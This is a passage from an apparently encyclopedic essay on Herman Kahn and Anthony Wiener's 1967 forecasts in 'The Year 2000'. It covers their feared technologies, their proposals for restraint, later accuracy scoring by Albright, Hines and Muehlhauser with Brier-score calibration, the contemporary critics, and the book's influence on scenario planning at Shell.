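Kahn and Wiener also expected technology to do harm. Besides automation and centralized records, the controversial group of innovations, numbers 26 to 50, included:

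- nuclear reactors in widespread use, and nuclear explosives for digging and mining (26 and 27)
- new techniques for surveillance and control of individuals and organizations (30)
- experiments with the overall environment, among which they listed the growing output of carbon dioxide (32)
- more reliable propaganda (33)
- cheap or excessively destructive weapons for a central war (36)
- drugs to control mood, personality and fantasies (39)
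- the ability to choose the sex of unborn children (40)

Their reasons were also mixed. They included the spread of nuclear weapons, the loss of privacy, and excessive governmental or private power over individuals. They also worried about overcentralized systems that would be vulnerable and deceptive, and about change too violent for smooth adjustment. The last and most interesting reason was that some innovations would force people to make decisions too complex and far-reaching to be safely trusted to anyone's judgment, "individual or collective".

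The Year 2000 sometimes sorts its items oddly. It leaves number 98, new and possibly very simple methods of lethal biological and chemical warfare, out of the controversial group. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had recruited trained chemists, released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

### Wiener's warnings in Washington

Wiener gave a shorter and more alarming list when he spoke to the Democratic women's club in March 1968. According to the newspaper account in Ghosts of DC, he said that organized crime or "a psychopathic intellectual" might use a nuclear bomb on a city. No criminal or terrorist has yet set off a nuclear weapon. In the same talk, he said the Soviet Union was unlikely to enter the Vietnam War even if the United States used nuclear weapons there.

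Wiener warned about the threat to privacy from computers collecting personal information at a central facility such as the proposed National Data Center, which would have combined the records of many federal agencies for statistical research. Congress objected and the government dropped the plan. Credit bureaus, marketing companies and later the internet eroded privacy anyway, without a central facility.

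Wiener also talked about oil spills, noting that the Japanese were planning a 500,000-ton tanker. The 70,000-ton Torrey Canyon had broken up off Cornwall the year before. He expected traffic so heavy that people would work at home by fax, and brain transplants that would require a decision on whether the recipient could vote. The account says that he and Kahn assumed the next century would look more like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people are drugged and contented, than George Orwell's *1984*.

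### What they feared and what they proposed

In the Daedalus list and in Wiener's talk, the danger comes from governments, criminals, companies and well-meaning officials who use powerful tools badly, or from side effects that nobody intended. None of Kahn and Wiener's stated reasons for caution is that a machine might act against human wishes, and they left the computer as "general intellectual collaborator" out of the controversial group.

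Norbert Wiener had already warned in *Science* in 1960 that if people build a machine whose operation they cannot interrupt in time, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Kahn and Anthony Wiener thought machines might equal people at many distinctively human abilities by 2000, but their warnings were about how people might use the machines.

Kahn and Wiener called a 1968 essay "Faustian Powers and Human Choices", and the title fits their worry about decisions too large for anyone's judgment. Kahn returned to the image with Brown and Martel in *Technology and the Faustian Bargain*. The three recall that Goethe's Faust had to use the powers he bought and then go on to the next project, or be damned. They thought civilization had made a similar commitment to science and industry. On that view, people can't really solve the problem by giving up technology and have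 to get better at choosing how to use it.

Kahn and Wiener therefore proposed that governments consider holding back particular innovations, and that somebody study the consequences first. In their forecast for the last third of the century, they wrote that the world would need "world-wide zoning ordinances and other restraints", but they gave little detail. Kahn gave the commission the example of Atoms for Peace, the American program that shared civilian nuclear technology from 1953. He said that experts had predicted it would help spread nuclear weapons, but that its promoters never bothered to check. He wanted anyone who recommended a policy to review it at least once or twice for ways it might be wrong. The book ends with a chapter on policy research, a service the Hudson Institute sold.

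Kahn and Wiener did not resolve the tension between introducing all hundred innovations as almost certain to occur and suggesting that governments might restrain a quarter of them. Worldwide zoning also requires close cooperation between countries, which they expected in only one of their three families of future worlds.

Restraint sometimes worked, mostly where a few governments controlled the technology. The United States ended its program of nuclear excavation in 1977, and the Soviet Union stopped about a decade later. Restraint worked much less well where millions of people could choose for themselves. Ultrasound and abortion let parents choose a child's sex, the power described in number 40. In 2000 China recorded about 117 newborn boys for every 100 girls, although its government had banned doctors from telling parents the sex of a fetus.

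## Later scoring, criticism and influence

The hundred innovations are an unusually good test of long-range forecasting because Kahn and Wiener numbered them, gave them a deadline and said roughly how sure they were. Several people have since scored the predictions.

### Albright's panel

Richard Albright of Bell Labs did the most careful scoring, once the deadline had passed. According to Muehlhauser, he recruited eight experts from a mix of industrial and academic backgrounds, who independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale:

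1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that had come true
2. "Okay": a good prediction that had come true
3. "Not Yet": something that might still happen
4. "Oops": just wrong
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the hundred passed.

This rule is harsh. If seven judges think a forecast came true and rate it "Okay", but the eighth says "Not Yet", the average is 17/8, or 2.125, and the forecast fails. It can pass only if another judge is impressed enough to rate it "Bingo", which puts dull forecasts that came true at a disadvantage. Muehlhauser notes that averaging such ratings is technically improper, but guesses that it made little difference to the overall picture.

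The panel gave its best ratings to cheap high-capacity communication (number 71), business computers (74), satellite broadcasts straight to the home (82) and the many uses of lasers (1). It gave its worst ratings to human hibernation for months or years (35), nuclear explosives for mining and power (27), cheap ground-based missile defense (79) and human hibernation for hours or days (19).

Two entries on hibernation seem like a lot, but Robert Prehoda may have suggested them. In a note in Daedalus, Kahn and Wiener thanked four people for suggestions, including Prehoda and Kahn's wife, Jane. Prehoda was an enthusiast for suspended animation who had helped to freeze the first cryonics patient in January 1967.

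The judges differed greatly on how many forecasts had come true. They agreed most about plainly worded entries such as the satellite broadcasts, and least about entries like "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which almost any decade could satisfy.

### Why computing did better

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computing and communication were correct, while every other field, from defense to biotechnology, scored 50% or less. The overall success rate is therefore higher than the rate for the other eight fields combined. If about fifteen of the hundred forecasts concerned computing and communication, about twelve of those came true, which leaves 33 successes among the other 85, or 39%.

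Albright attributes the gap to trends that anyone could see in 1967. The technologies underlying computing were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. Greater capability made more complex applications possible, and lower costs let more people experiment, learn and contribute improvements, which kept the trend going. Albright advises forecasters to look for other technologies with this kind of feedback loop.

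This is plausible, but it rests on one field that did well, and Albright identified the loop after seeing the results. Many trends look sustained until they stop. Airliners, for example, had been getting faster for decades by 1967 but have barely got faster since. The software engineer Dan Luu, who scored the predictions of several well-known futurists, found that Ray Kurzweil relied heavily on exponential trends and got only 7% of his predictions right. Luu also says that Alvin Toffler tended to declare trends important just as they were about to end.

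The loop also did much less for "true" artificial intelligence, which needed new ideas as well as cheap machines.

### Other counts

Albright's result surprised the futurist Andy Hines, because he and his colleagues had scored their own forecasts at about 67%. He graded the book's hundred forecasts strictly and found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. Hines already knew the panel's answer and had worked with Albright, so his count isn't fully independent. But he got nearly the same total without an averaging rule, which suggests that Muehlhauser's guess about the averaging was right.

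The gap between 45% and 49% is small for this field. Luu, for example, found 7% accuracy in a list of Kurzweil's predictions that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited as showing 86%.

A hit rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for very conservative predictions and for taking the other side of other people's bad bets. The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts* reports that the marketing professor Steven Schnaars, in his 1989 book *Megamistakes*, found only about 20% of the technological forecasts he reviewed accurate. By comparison 45% is quite good, although Schnaars scored different forecasts by different rules.

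### How overconfident were they?

Muehlhauser takes Kahn and Wiener's remark about agreeing with 90 to 95% of the hopeful opinions to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to come true. On that reading they were grossly overconfident, because they were right 45% of the time. For comparison, he cites a review of calibration experiments in which untrained people answered general knowledge questions of medium or high difficulty. When they said they were 90% sure, they were right 70 to 80% of the time.

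The Brier score, a standard measure of such forecasts, shows how costly this was. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p* and subtract the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the difference, then average over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. With 92.5% confidence in every entry and 45 of the hundred correct, the score is

0.45 × (0.925 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.925 − 0)² ≈ 0.47.

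Somebody who knew nothing about technology and answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Muehlhauser also considers a kinder reading. Perhaps Kahn and Wiener meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations had "a great likelihood" of happening, where a great likelihood is something like 65 to 90 percent. He finds this tempting because so many of the entries are radical and specific, and it is hard to imagine anyone being 90% sure of them. But it doesn't rescue the forecasts:

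| Confidence in each entry | Brier score with 45 of 100 correct |
|---|---|
| 92.5% (Muehlhauser's preferred reading) | 0.47 |
| 77.5% (middle of the kinder reading) | 0.35 |
| 65% (bottom of the kinder reading) | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

Muehlhauser rejects the more charitable reading because of the second list. Kahn and Wiener called its twenty-five possibilities "substantially less likely" than the hundred on the first list, but gave them odds as high as 5 to 1, or 83%. Muehlhauser reasons that they must therefore have been more than 83% sure of each of the hundred.

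This argument assumes that the probabilities of entries on the two lists could not overlap, but "substantially less likely" might only compare typical entries from each list. Kahn and Wiener could have put most of the hundred at about 75% and most of the twenty-five at about 50% without contradicting themselves. The verdict of overconfidence still holds, but whether they were "grossly" overconfident depends on how one reads a single sentence in parentheses.

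If 80% of the computing entries came true, giving each one 92.5% confidence yields a Brier score of about 0.18, which is better than the 0.25 from giving each one a 50% chance.

Muehlhauser adds three caveats. Nobody polled experts in 1967 about the same hundred innovations, so there is no baseline for telling surprising forecasts from obvious ones. Many entries are too vague to judge properly. The book is also unclear about how far Kahn and Wiener meant to predict anything.

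The missing baseline matters for judging whether Kahn and Wiener knew more than other people. It matters much less for judging their calibration, which requires only their stated confidence and the outcomes. The vagueness of the entries is a more serious problem, because a generous judge could count many doubtful ones as correct. But even if all of Hines's near misses counted as successes, the total would be 74, well short of 90.

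### Clarification or prophecy?

The third caveat is also the usual defense of the book. Hines says forecasts are often best as part of a range of alternatives meant to provoke thinking. In an essay on his methods that Muehlhauser quotes, Kahn similarly wrote that his first objective was to "stimulate and stretch the imagination", and he compared the work to describing the important horses in a race without trying to pick the winner. In the book, he and Wiener wrote that long-range studies were probably most useful as context for studies looking five or ten years ahead, which could influence policy.

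If that was the aim, a hit rate is the wrong test. Fred Iklé had proposed a better one in Daedalus, in the article printed directly after Kahn and Wiener's. He pointed out that many trivial or useless predictions come true, so he judged predictions by their purpose rather than by accuracy alone. A "guiding prediction" describes the consequences of different things we might do, and one set of guiding predictions is better than another if following it leads to a future we like more. Other predictions entertain, or satisfy a "spiritual" curiosity about where the world is heading.

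One of his examples was a warmer climate by 2000. Even if we could not prevent it, we would still have to choose among remedies, and a useful forecast would compare their results. Kahn and Wiener's entry 32 mentioned carbon dioxide but compared no remedies.

Most of the hundred innovations fail Iklé's test for the same reason. He complained that much writing about the future consisted of "collections of random predictions" that were intriguing to read but made no difference to what anyone would do. He didn't name the other contributors to the issue, but the description fits Kahn and Wiener's list rather well. The canonical variations do better, because Iklé thought that predicting only one future was a common mistake when people could plan for several.

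Accuracy still matters when a forecast is meant to guide decisions. Suppose a government can prepare for each of the hundred innovations at a cost of $80 million, and the preparation is worth $100 million if the innovation arrives and nothing if it doesn't. If the government is 92.5% confident that each will arrive, it expects to gain an average of $12.5 million per innovation. If only 45% arrive, it loses an average of $35 million per innovation.

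Iklé conceded that his own standard was hard to apply. We can judge a guiding prediction only in hindsight, and even then we rarely know what would have happened if we had followed a different one. People's values also change, and he wondered whether by 2000 a new exploit in space would interest the public about as much as a new dam in Oklahoma. By then, many shuttle flights did attract little notice.

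### What the critics said

Most reviewers in 1967 and 1968 were more interested in whether anyone should be making the forecasts than in whether they would come true. Time called Kahn and Wiener "two professional prophets" and described futurism as soothsaying that had developed a scientific approach.

The New York Review of Books, reviewing the Daedalus collection in September 1968, preferred Kahn and Wiener's projections of population and GNP to their list of innovations. It called human hibernation and programmed dreams "delightful fantasies" and said the forecasts had only amusement value without an explanation of how Kahn and Wiener chose them. The complaint about the missing explanation was fair, and Albright's panel later put hibernation at the bottom of the list. But the best estimate for American GNP was nearly twice the real figure, while the computing entries on the list did well.

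The same review objected that the commission drew its members from the establishment and that they hardly mentioned capitalism. It asked who would do the jobs people took only out of necessity if family incomes reached $16,000 to $64,000 by 2000. This was a better question than most of the commission's, although Americans went on wanting more income and kept working. The review also argued that the commission had confused prediction with advocacy, and that scientists should forecast without being responsible for how people used the results. Iklé held nearly the opposite view, that a forecast unconnected to any action was mostly entertainment.

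The sociologist Robert Nisbet (1968), in *The Year 2000 and All That*, mocked the "historical-prediction business". In a passage reprinted on the website Hyehudi, he imagined ancient Egyptian statisticians calculating how many pyramids the earth would have in two thousand years. He argued that forecasters can only project what persists, and that a genius, a prophet, a maniac or a random event may upset the projection at any time. Kahn and Wiener had said much the same about surprises, but they thought the projection was still worth having. Their figures for world population support their view, but they also projected 350 million people for the Soviet Union, which dissolved before 2000 in the kind of upset Nisbet described.

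The media theorist Marshall McLuhan had another objection to the book. In *Take Today*, McLuhan and Nevitt (1972) wrote that its "merely quantitative projections have no human content whatever". This complaint is odd, because the book discusses hobbies, drive-in churches and alienated youth in detail. The numbers are also the easiest part to check. Bell reported in *Daedalus* that McLuhan himself had predicted that hovercraft would make the wheel and the highway obsolete by 2000.

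Later critics put more weight on the period in which Kahn and Wiener were writing. In *Back to the future again*, a review of Schnaars's *Megamistakes*, Woudhuysen (1989) writes that the excitement of the Apollo program affected nearly every forecaster of the 1960s. Experts agreed with each other and found it very hard to escape the mood. Woudhuysen's example of this optimism is Kahn and Wiener's entry 20, on cheap one-of-a-kind goods, which factories were still far from producing in 1989. But Woudhuysen also thought Kahn had been nearly right about the darker side of the late twentieth century, including genetic fingerprinting and electronic bracelets for offenders confined to their homes.

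The Cold War shaped the book's alternatives as well as its main forecast. Four of the eight canonical variations are defined partly by whether the Communist movement is eroding or dynamic. Iklé had noticed a similar problem in the commission as a whole, whose agenda was almost identical to President Johnson's Great Society program, announced the year before. He thought this should give its members pause. He also admitted he shared the era's faith in ever-growing science and technology, and suspected this faith might one day look as narrow as the outlook of medieval scribes.

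### Influence

The book still made Kahn the leading figure in futurology. Muehlhauser quotes Kahn's biographer B. Bruce-Briggs, who called it "the single most important work in the field". Bruce-Briggs sometimes co-wrote with Kahn, so he was not a neutral judge. Kahn's fame later faded. According to Commentary's *Know-It-All*, Bruce-Briggs had to self-publish the first biography of Kahn in 2000, after several commercial setbacks.

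Kahn's methods lasted better than his forecasts. The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* treats his scenarios as the first of many techniques for studying the future that came out of RAND. The second was the Delphi method, which polls experts repeatedly. Gordon and Helmer used it in 1964, and the National Academies describe it as still widely used. Delphi produces dates and estimates that people can check later, whereas a scenario is meant to make people think about a situation they would otherwise ignore.

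Companies took up scenarios because, like the Air Force, they had to make expensive commitments decades ahead without knowing what the world would be like. The best-known case is Royal Dutch Shell, where the planners Ted Newland and Pierre Wack adapted Kahn's approach in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Wack found the first attempts of little use to managers because they only laid out uncertainties everybody already knew about. He began to separate what was bound to happen from what was still open, and to aim the scenarios at the assumptions behind particular decisions. This brought scenarios much closer to what Iklé had asked for. In 1972 Shell's planners showed managers a scenario in which oil-producing countries limited supply and the price jumped. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74.

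The book has also served as data on how well people forecast, a use Kahn and Wiener probably did not intend. Muehlhauser evaluated it for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know how far ahead it could sensibly plan its grants.
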